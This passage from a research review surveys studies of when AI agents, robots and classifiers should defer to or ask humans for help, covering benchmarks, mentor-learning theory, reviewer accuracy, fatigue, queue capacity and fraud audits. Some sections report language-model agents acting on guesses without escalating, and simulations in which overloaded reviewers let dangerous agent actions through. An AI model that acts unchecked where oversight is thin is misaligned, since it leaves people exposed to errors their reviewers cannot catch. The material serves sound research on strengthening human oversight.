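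Agents can learn to ask when the novelty is more obvious. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to name handwritten digits for 1 point each, with an extra action that always earned 0.25 points. Nobody told the agent that this action was safe. The method trained many copies of the reward model and chose actions that did well under the most pessimistic ones. The most cautious agent picked the extra action for 2% of digits, 89% of pictures of clothing and 68% of letters. An ordinary agent picked it for less than 2% of the clothing. But each image was a separate decision, so the agent could never ask too late, and the pictures of clothing differed from digits in nearly every pixel.

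### Nineteen environments and a price on help

The CoinRun study tested only one shift in one game, and it did not penalise the agent for asking for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits with a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". At every step, a rule determines whether the trained agent or an expert acts. The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks with written instructions. The test versions differ from the training versions in features such as maze size, difficulty or block colour.

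For each step the expert takes, the agent loses a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over control earns roughly nothing. The final score averages over six values of α from 1/6 to 1, so it doesn't show which rule is best for an operator with a particular α.

The methods included five confidence scores, Deep SVDD on various inputs, random asking at a tuned rate, and three fixed rules: always use the expert, never use the expert, or toss a coin at each step. Tuning was difficult because the agent could not practise with the expert or in the test environment. Danesh and colleagues instead tuned in the training environment, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. They then used the threshold that worked best there in the test.

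No method did best in more than three of the 19 environments. Tuned methods did best in 14 and fixed rules in the other five. Random asking again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. The cost model implies that, for separate cases, random review never beats both full review and no review. This may not hold in a sequence, because a few early corrections can change the rest of a run.

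Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the opposite of the CoinRun result. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple scores are often enough when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than how its surroundings look.

The benchmark also includes an oracle, a rule trained with full access to the expert and the test environment. Existing methods often fell far short of it, especially in the games and robot tasks. Choosing their thresholds with perfect knowledge of test performance helped little in most environments. Replacing the threshold rules with the oracle's more flexible ones brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments, so the methods' main weakness was that they relied on one score and one cutoff. Oracles that received the raw observation usually beat those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities, which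 agrees with the CoinRun finding. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not build a suitable rehearsal, so tuning would probably work less well elsewhere.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) compared rules for when to ask for help at the same number of requests. An agent in a grid world could buy advice from a small language model. Before each request, it estimated how much the possible answers would improve its decision and compared this with the price. On one task, the agent made about 75 requests and its return was about 0.03 higher than with never asking. Constant asking used 3,400 requests and did worse than never asking, because the adviser was often wrong. On a second task, the rule made no measurable difference.

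When the number of requests was equal, though, the rule beat random asking in only one of four combinations of task and adviser, and it never clearly beat making the same number of requests early in each episode. Shihab and colleagues conclude that the gain came from asking a sensible number of times on a task where advice helps, not from choosing the right moments.

### The theory of asking a mentor

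A detector with a fixed threshold learns nothing from the help it receives. In theory, an agent that learns from each answer can need less and less help while staying nearly as safe as its helper. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff μ of an action as the chance that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through *T* steps is the product of the payoffs:

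μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so if every payoff is 0.999, the agent gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. The agent never observes the payoffs and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Most learning theory requires only that the *average* loss per step shrink to zero, but here the *total* added risk has to shrink.

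This goal cannot be achieved in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are problems that the mentor handles with perfect safety but on which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others.

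Two further assumptions make the goal achievable. The first, local generalisation, is that copying the mentor's action from a similar state, instead of asking again, adds a risk of at most a constant λ times the distance between the two states. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where no mistake is catastrophic.

The agent then follows a short procedure:

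1. A base learner, trained on the mentor's answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts.
4. The agent also asks at random steps, so that the base learner keeps improving.

This is a nearest-neighbour detector whose set of familiar examples grows with each request.

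*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to any good enough base learner. The paper sets ε to *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)), where *n* is how many numbers describe a state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the base learner makes about *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)) mistakes, and each one that gets through adds at most λε to the risk. The number of mistakes grows with *T*, but the risk from each shrinks faster, so the total added risk falls as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). The share of steps on which the agent asks falls at the same rate.

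With *n* = 1, λ = 1 and a million steps, this comes to about 32 mistakes that each add at most 0.1% to the risk, or about 3% in total. The agent asks on about 3% of steps. Most real states take far more than ten numbers to describe, but even with *n* = 10, the agent would ask on about half of the million steps, and its rate of asking would not fall to 1% until *T* reached 10⁴⁴.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one first action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without a mentor can only guess which is which. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent reaches. Under those definitions, an agent stuck in Hell counts as a success because no action there could do better.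 Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compare their total rewards. The agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both fall to zero as *T* grows.

An evaluation of a real agent can have the same error as those earlier definitions if it scores each decision only against what was still possible at that point. An agent that ruined its task at step 3 could then score well on steps 4 to 50.

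The guarantee requires exact distances between states. In CoinRun, for example, a level with a misplaced coin looks familiar if distance is measured in features that leave out the coin. Plaut and colleagues liken having exact distances to having a perfect OOD detector, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor's payoff is 0.999 per step, an agent that matches the mentor exactly has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

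### Robots that ask for help

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a detector for a robot arm in a toy kitchen. The arm's controller is a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a sequence of tokens encoding a short movement. The detector receives four measures of uncertainty for each token, and a small network turns the sequence of measures into a decision to ask for help or proceed. An annotator had marked a step as needing help if the planned movement did not contribute to the task.

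The researchers tested the detector on ordinary runs and on runs with new object positions, new orientations and unfamiliar objects. They report the detection rate in the table's second row. The other rows are approximate values derived from the precision and accuracy they report.

| | Ordinary runs | Shifted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that needed help | 27% | 43% |
| Share of those steps that the detector flagged | 78% | 43% |
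| Steps on which the robot asked | 27% | 25% |
| Steps that needed help and went unflagged | 6% | 25% |

As in CoinRun, the robot needed much more help under shift but asked for it about as often as before. Someone monitoring only the number of requests therefore could not have detected that misses had quadrupled.

Karli and colleagues compared this with conformal prediction, which uses past data to set a threshold that keeps misses below a chosen limit, here 20%. Using the entropy of the output, conformal prediction flagged about 75% of the steps that needed help under shift. But it flagged roughly 70% of all steps, and its accuracy was about 50%.

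Because labeling every step is slow, a second version learned only from whether each whole run succeeded. It rarely interrupted successful runs, asking for help about once every eight runs, compared with about 0.7 times per run for the version trained on step labels. But in failing runs, which lasted about 15 steps, it first asked around step 8, while the step-trained version first asked between steps 5 and 6. The study measured whether requests matched the labels, so it cannot show whether help at either point would have saved the run.

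A robot can also use the answers it receives to decide when to ask again. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes ConformalDAgger, a method in which the robot puts an interval around each action it plans and asks for help once the interval is wide enough. The interval widens when a person supplies an action that falls outside it, and narrows by a ninth as much when the action falls inside. These changes cancel out when one action in ten falls outside.

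In a simulated task, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and in the fifth round the expert switched to a different goal. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps on which the expert acted rose from about 20% to about 60% in that round. The share stayed near 30% with another method, in which the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree. Once the researchers retrained the robot, it also learned the new goal faster with ConformalDAgger.

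Only the correct action changed in this test, while the robot's position and surroundings stayed the same. This was a concept shift, which an input-only detector would have missed. ConformalDAgger could detect it because it compares the robot's plans with the expert's actions. This comparison requires some feedback that the robot has not asked for. The simulated expert stepped in at random on 20% of steps throughout, which accounts for nearly all of the 20% before the switch. These interventions serve the same purpose as random audits of unflagged cases, and an operator has to pay for them even when nothing changes.

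When the robot instead started from a new position, which is a shift in the inputs, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the other methods. Zhao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that wiped a whiteboard, with a person guiding it by remote control. When the person changed from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot asked for many more corrections.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents can ask for help in words, but recent tests show that they often fail to. These tests mostly use incomplete instructions rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the agent faces a similar choice between guessing and asking. *Act or Escalate?* (April 2026) describes this choice using the two costs in the cost model, the cost of a wrong action and the labour cost of a human decision. It finds that overconfident models act when they should hand over, underconfident models hand over decisions they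 could handle, and models differ widely.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential details in each. An agent could recover a detail by asking a targeted question. A language model played the human, returning the stored answer if the question matched one of these details and otherwise replying that the question was irrelevant. The table shows how often four leading models of the time solved a task at least once in three attempts.

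| | Database, full details | Database, must ask | Programming, full details | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

Part of the fall comes from misses adding up over a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four gaps in a typical task on about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% observed.

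Asking everything at the start would not have worked either. When Claude could read the database task but not explore the database, it found only 11% of the gaps, because most appear only after work begins. Newer models may be better at asking for help, and models can be trained to do it. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions, and it solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

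A good question can still come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by removing a detail from each task and supplying it at a fixed point in the agent's work, instead of letting the agent decide to ask for it. The table shows success within three attempts on one set of tool-use tasks, when the missing detail was the goal or a data source.

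| When the detail arrived | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A question is therefore worth less as the work proceeds. Asking about the goal is worth up to 38% of the loss from a failed task at the 10% point, 10% at the 30% point and nothing by the 70% point. An agent with a fixed threshold would treat the question as worth the same at all three points.

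Telling the agent about a data source late appeared to do harm, though some of these groups of tasks were small. The paper's summary goes too far in extending this to every kind of missing detail. On a set of programming tasks, the agent succeeded 68% of the time when told about a missing rule at the 90% point, compared with 56% when never told.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask for help on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

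### What a simulated expert leaves out

Nearly all of these helpers are programs, so researchers can run thousands of trials and compare asking rules with the same helper at the same rate of asking. These comparisons showed how well asking at random works, which tests with people would rarely be large enough to show. Simulated helpers can also reveal failures that no human reviewer could fix. For example, if an agent doesn't ask until it has passed the coin, help will come late whoever gives it.

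As in the fraud experiment, though, the designers decided in advance how well the helper would perform, so these tests cannot measure how much human review helps. The CoinRun helper had trained on the levels that were new to the agent, and the HiL-Bench helper had the exact answer to every registered gap.

Handing over control is also unrealistically easy. In CoinRun, the helper could take over for a single time step and hand back control at the next. A person would need time to see what was happening, and Trinh and colleagues suggest longer handovers as a more realistic model. YRC-Bench applies the same penalty to every step of help, but a person's first step after an interruption probably takes much more effort than the tenth. If the penalty reflected that extra effort, a rule that scatters single requests at random would lose much of its appeal.

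A delayed answer helps less, even if it is perfect. Suppose an agent asks about its goal 10% of the way through a task and keeps working while it waits. If the reply arrives 30% of the way through, then on Gulati and colleagues' figures it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, instead of the 38 points from an immediate reply. The agent could avoid this loss by pausing until the reply arrives, but each question would then lengthen the task. Pausing is also often impossible for a moving car, though a robot arm can usually do it.

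## Studies and simulations of human reviewers

The cost model uses a single error rate, *h*, for the reviewer, and the river study simulated reviewers' mistakes by reversing correct answers at random. Real reviewers find some cases harder than others, and the gate selects which cases they see. Experiments with people can show whether an error rate measured in everyday work also applies to flagged cases.

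### Accuracy on the cases a gate selects

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model decides whether each photograph shows an animal, and a gate sends a person the roughly 1% of photographs with intermediate scores. Individual volunteers who label these photographs match the consensus label about 96% of the time, so a simulation based on their record would set *h* at about 4%.

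The researchers showed 80 of the deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. With no message about the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison with 96% is not exact, because these were different people and the researchers had picked photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them. But participants also tended to do worse where the model had failed, getting 50.5% of those photographs right, compared with about 66% of the ones it had classified correctly.

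The model was right on 57.7% of all deferred photographs. Weighting the participants' two accuracy figures by the shares of photographs the model got right and wrong gives an overall accuracy of about 60%. Review would then raise accuracy on flagged photographs by about two percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 2% of what an error costs. With the volunteers' 4% error rate instead, the limit would be 38%.

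### Deferral messages and displayed answers

Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The note alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because participants expected a difficult photograph and looked harder. The prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on photographs the model had got wrong, and raised it by 5.1 points on those the model had got right.

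On these figures, seeing the model's answer helps a reviewer only if the model is right on more than 63% of flagged cases. The better a gate is at finding the model's errors, the more reason there is to hide the answer.

Hiding a model's output may not be enough. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and an AI system scored each condition from 0 to 100. Every clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the scores. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions whose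 scores were hidden from that group.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought overtreatment back to its usual level but left missed treatments as common as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm that it was not. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to other conditions. Undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients, so the five-point gain in accuracy probably overstates the benefit of withholding.

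The three cases without AI always came first, and missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups. Tiredness or hurry in the later cases could have caused that rise, regardless of what the screen showed. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether they did.

### Rare classes in the review queue

A gate also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a rare class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare class.

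Pesenti and colleagues tested how class imbalance in a review queue affects reviewers by asking 226 online participants to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. In one group, half of the images were smooth, and participants were right 75% of the time. In the other two groups, one class made up 90% of the images, and accuracy was 65% and 66%.

The galaxy participants made their extra mistakes on the common class. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, they recognised 62% of the smooth ones and 86% of the others. They must therefore have called only about 57% of the images smooth, which suggests that they expected a more even mix, and they received no feedback that could have corrected this. Their accuracy averaged over the two classes was 74%, so they could still tell the galaxies apart about as well as the balanced group. Earlier research on visual search would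 have predicted that people miss the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues cite experiments in which observers overlooked targets that appeared in 10% or less of the images, and similar findings among newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening.

A reviewer with this bias misses few rare cases but raises many false alarms, which may be the less harmful mistake if the rare class is a disease. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix of classes may be uneven. This could reduce the false alarms, but it might also lead reviewers to overlook rare cases again.

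If people overlook rare cases, the cost model makes full review look better than it is. In the worked example at 1% shift, 1 in 100 cases is shifted for a person who reviews everything, compared with about 12 in 100 for a person who reviews only flagged cases. The model assumes the same error rate for both reviewers, although the person who reviews everything may well miss a larger share of the shifted cases.

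### Time per review

Flagged cases can take longer to review than ordinary ones. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a difficult photograph takes 5 to 10 seconds to label and an easy one takes a second. They calculate that the gate would cut a month's labelling from 302 hours to 3, but the 302 hours allow 10 seconds for each of about 109,000 photographs. If each easy photograph took one second, full review would take about 33 hours, and the flagged 1% would account for up to 8.5% of that time. An operator who estimated the review cost *c* from the average photograph would set it far too low.

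Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, measured review time with and without a display of the model's uncertainty. The model outlined lesions on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the spine, and nine physicians each judged the outlines for 30 patients (270 evaluations). For half of the patients, the physicians also saw a coloured map of the model's uncertainty. Reviews took an average of 38.6 seconds with the map and 45.2 without it, a 15% reduction. With the map, average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

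Faster review is a saving only if physicians still catch the errors, and Duan and colleagues did not measure whether they did. In the worked example, cutting the cost of review by 15% saves about 0.7 units. A rise of 0.7 percentage points in the reviewer's error rate would cancel that saving, and 270 evaluations are far too few to detect such a rise.

Higher trust is not clearly a benefit either. The same model drew the outlines in both conditions, and it had done relatively badly on a third of the patients. A useful map would raise trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones, but the study reports only averages over both. The map marked the faulty region in four of the five worst outlines, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 28% to over 99%.

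### Fatigue

A reviewer's accuracy can also change over a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases (their specificity) in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in a large image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, though these nine may be unusual. In the galaxy study, by contrast, accuracy did not decline over 150 images.

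If accuracy does fall with workload, a gate that flags more cases may catch fewer errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. A program gives each action a risk score and escalates it to a simulated reviewer if the score reaches a threshold. The reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action at review number *n* is:

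*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The constant *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but has only a 50% chance of stopping one at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
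|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the program escalates too little, dangerous actions run without review. If it escalates too much, harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. A capacity of 25 would be pessimistic for the galaxy participants, although judging whether a command is safe is a different task. The results also depend on one author's labels, which mark 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same actions as three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their majority verdict matched the author's label only 74% of the time.

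The order of the queue also affects how many dangerous actions get through. If they were spread evenly, the formula implies that just over half would get through at full escalation with a capacity of 25. The reported 57% therefore probably reflects a queue in which dangerous actions tend to come late. An operator who can delay actions could put the riskiest ones first, when the reviewer is fresh.

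### When shift fills the queue

More shift increases both the number of flags and the value of each review. In the worked example, the operator has staff for 600 reviews a day, which is enough for the 565 flags expected at 1% shift but not for the 1,150 expected at 10%. The net benefit of a review, which is its break-even cost minus its price of 5, rises from 1.3 at 1% shift to 18 at 10%, when 550 flags a day would go unreviewed.

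If the operator holds those 550 cases for later, clearing them takes about 16 ordinary days, because each has time for only 35 extra reviews. In the long run, staff can keep up only if fewer than 6% of days are high-shift days like this one. The operator could instead ask staff to review all 1,150 cases the same day. Rushed reviewers make more mistakes, but this would still be better than reviewing a random 600 as long as their average error rate stayed below about 12%, compared with the usual 3%.

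Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive how a gate's threshold should respond to such pressure. In their model, cases arrive at random, each with a risk score *s*. The AI system's reliability switches at random between states, and θ denotes the current one. The best policy sends a case to a person when:

*a*(*s*, θ) ≥ *c* + [*V*(*q* + 1, θ) − *V*(*q*, θ)]

Here *a*(*s*, θ) is the expected cost of letting the AI system decide, *q* is the number of cases waiting or under review, and *V* is the expected future cost. The term in square brackets is therefore the cost of adding one case to the queue. It grows as the queue lengthens, so the threshold rises too.

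A fall in reliability has two opposite effects on the review threshold. It makes errors more likely at every risk score, which lowers the threshold. It also means that more cases will soon need review, which makes space in the queue more valuable and raises the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the first effect is at least as large as the second, but they have to assume that this condition holds.

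Their simulation sets the cost of an automatic decision at 50*s*² in the normal state and 100*s*² in the degraded one, with a review cost of 2. If adding one more case to the queue costs 6, the threshold is 0.4 in the normal state, because 50 × 0.4² = 2 + 6, and about 0.28 in the degraded one. If degradation also raised the queue cost from 6 to 14, the threshold would stay at 0.4. People would see no more cases than before, even though each automatic decision would cost twice as much.

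Wang and Rachev also prove that no threshold can make up for having too few reviewers. Suppose an operator limits the expected loss from automatic decisions. If meeting that limit sends cases to reviewers faster, on average, than they can handle, either the queue grows without end or the operator breaks the limit. The operator can avoid both only by hiring reviewers or turning cases away. The 6% limit on high-shift days in the worked example is a simple instance of this result.

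The simulation is weaker evidence than the proofs. The reported cost is 58.4 for a fixed threshold, 27.0 for one that responds only to the backlog, and 26.1 for one that also responds to reliability. But the fixed policy's average queue of 0.22 cases implies that it sent only about 3% of cases to reviewers. If the costs are per minute, as the stated parameters suggest, standard queueing formulas give a cost of about 23 for a fixed threshold of 0.3, which sends 42% of cases to review. That is lower than all three reported figures, so the simulation does not establish that a changing threshold does much better than a well-chosen fixed one. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or tire.

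### Matching cases to reviewers

An operator who can't add reviewers can still improve decisions by choosing who handles each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance that an automatic decision is right, and another estimates the chance that each expert would be right on a given case. A solver then assigns cases in batches to maximise the expected number of correct decisions, within a limit on each person's workload.

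Suppose reviewer A has a 95% chance of being right on the first of two cases and 90% on the second, while reviewer B has 90% and 60%, and each can take one case. Giving the first case to A, who is better at it, and the second to B yields 1.55 correct decisions on average, while swapping them yields 1.8.

DeCCaF needs only one expert's answer per training case, which matches the records most companies have. The operator sets workload limits when assigning cases, so the limits can change with staffing without retraining.

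Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and a classifier sharing the work about equally. They report that it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average over six scenarios. It clearly beat the main alternative, which gives each case to the best analyst still available, in five of the six. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as rejecting a legitimate customer, the costs per 100 alerts were as follows, counting a missed fraud as 1:

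| Policy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Reject every application | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Best available analyst | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

Alves and colleagues did not include the cost of the analysts' time, but their table can be used to calculate how much a review could cost before it stops being worthwhile. Compared with the classifier alone, DeCCaF saves the cost of 1.18 missed frauds and uses about 90 human decisions, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 1.3% of a missed fraud. With random assignment, the limit is about 0.6%, so better matching roughly doubles the value of the same reviews. As in the earlier fraud experiment, though, the researchers designed the analysts to be useful, with each one's decisions costing less on average than rejecting all alerts.

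DeCCaF treats each analyst's skill as constant, whereas Mou and colleagues' deferral rule adjusts to changes in an expert's accuracy. It uses a network that receives the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it on small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real labellers over a session. Their rule made final decisions 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a rule that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the labellers' actual answers, though with 200 answers per person the smallest could have been due to chance.

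Most of this gain came from knowing when in a session the expert usually does well. Removing all feedback on the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points when the expert followed the usual pattern. Feedback helped more, by up to 0.58 points, when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. On chest X-rays, the area under the curve for the whole system rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make differences between methods easier to see.

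These experiments varied the expert but not the classification task. As the expert tires, the rule leaves more cases to the model, which makes sense only if the model is still reliable. Under distribution shift, a busy day can tire the reviewer just as the model gets worse. If the model stays confident on unfamiliar inputs, the rule would return cases to it that it can't handle.

The rule also learns about the expert only from deferred cases, so a system that has nearly stopped deferring cannot detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check the expert's performance. Alves and colleagues propose giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, partly because an analyst who receives all the hardest cases would otherwise look worse than those who receive easier ones.

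## Evidence from operational records and deployed systems

When a gate is in daily use, reviewers judge only the cases it flags. Usually nobody checks the rest, so silent failures go unrecorded. Deng studies this problem in fraud operations, where many missed frauds are discovered only later, through a customer's dispute or an investigation.

### Approve, review or block

In Deng's setting, a model gives each transaction a fraud score between 0 and 1. The system approves transactions that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. Automatic approvals and blocks have separate error limits. In most of Deng's tests, the limits allowed at most 2% of approved transactions to be fraudulent and at most 5% of blocked ones to be legitimate.

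A fraud team cannot confirm from past labels and today's scores alone that its automatic approvals are still within the error limit. Deng proves this by comparing two extreme cases. Suppose the system approves 1,000 transactions today, none of which has a label yet. They might all be legitimate or all be fraudulent, and the team's observations so far fit both cases. Any procedure must therefore give the same result in both, although the error rate is zero in one and 100% in the other. The second case is far-fetched, but the team can rule it out only by assuming something about how fast fraud changes. Stable scores can't replace that assumption, because a new kind of fraud may get the same scores as legitimate purchases.

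Deng's remedy combines an explicit assumption with random audits. The team audits a fixed share of all transactions, including ones the system would approve. It also declares in advance how much the error rate could rise per day. The system may then approve a range of scores automatically only if:

upper bound on the audited error rate + daily rise × average age of the labels ≤ error limit

The upper bound allows for sampling error in the audit. On the first test day in one dataset, the team had labels for 6,643 audited transactions with scores up to 0.0373, and 85 of them (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The system, which assumed no change over time, approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 transactions. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. The true fraud rate among the approvals, which nobody could have known that day,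 was 1.48%.

The labels were 15 days old on average. If the team had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been about 2.06%, and the system could not have approved that range of scores.

### What audits cost and what they allow

Deng tested the method on three public datasets: online payments (IEEE-CIS), card transactions (ULB-Worldline) and bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++). The table shows the averages when the team assumes no change over time and labels arrive after three periods. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card transactions and one dataset time step for bitcoin.

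| | Online payments | Card transactions | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Limit on fraud among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Decided automatically | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Needing human work | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among automatic approvals | 1.4% | 0.014% | 1.9% |

The second pair of percentages adds up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automatic decisions. For online payments, analysts decide 15.6% of transactions and audit a tenth of the other 84.4%, so they review about 24% in total.

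More audits can reduce or increase the total human workload. When Deng varied the audit rate for online payments, the human workload was 27.0% with 5% audits, 23.2% with 10%, 29.5% with 20% and 37.6% with 30%. These figures imply that raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% increased automation from about 77% to 85%, which saved more work than the extra audits added. Raising it from 10% to 30% increased automation by about four points, too little to offset the extra audits.

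Delay makes each audit less useful without making it cheaper. On the bitcoin data with 20% audits, automation fell from 75.3% when labels arrived at once to 42.4% when they took seven periods. The assumed rate of change matters even more:

| Assumed rise per period, as a share of the error limit | Online payments automated | Card transactions automated | Bitcoin automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
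| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For online payments, 2.5% of the limit is a rise of 0.05 percentage points a day, and when the system allows for that much change, it automates almost no decisions. But on a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, the system still automated 99.2% of decisions at the 10% setting, so teams can't all use the same figure to decide when to return to full review.

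Choosing the allowance is the hardest part. Deng tried to estimate it from earlier data, but the audits were so sparse that the resulting upper limits on change were 8 to 16 times the permitted error rate. Setting the allowance too low makes the method much more likely to authorise automation wrongly. In simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, it did so up to 4% of the time with the correct allowance, 61% with half of it and nearly 100% with none.

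The three main datasets contain no clear example of fresh audits preventing harm. Fixed thresholds, which Deng set once from earlier audits, also kept the overall fraud rate among approvals within each limit. Counting the same monitoring audits, these thresholds required human work on 26.3%, 29.1% and 39.4% of transactions, less than Deng's method on two of the three datasets. Fresh audits are meant to protect against a change that apparently did not occur in these periods.

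Workload also peaks well above its average. In the card data, analysts had to decide more than half of all transactions in 41% of the observed hours, and every transaction in the worst hours. A team staffed for the 46% average would often fall behind.

### Two break-even costs for fraud review

Deng gives a formula for the review cost at which partial automation and full review cost the same. With *N* transactions and *H* human reviews, it is:

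*c*\* = [η*V*_A + γ*V*_L − (1 − η)*V*_B] / (*N* − *H*)

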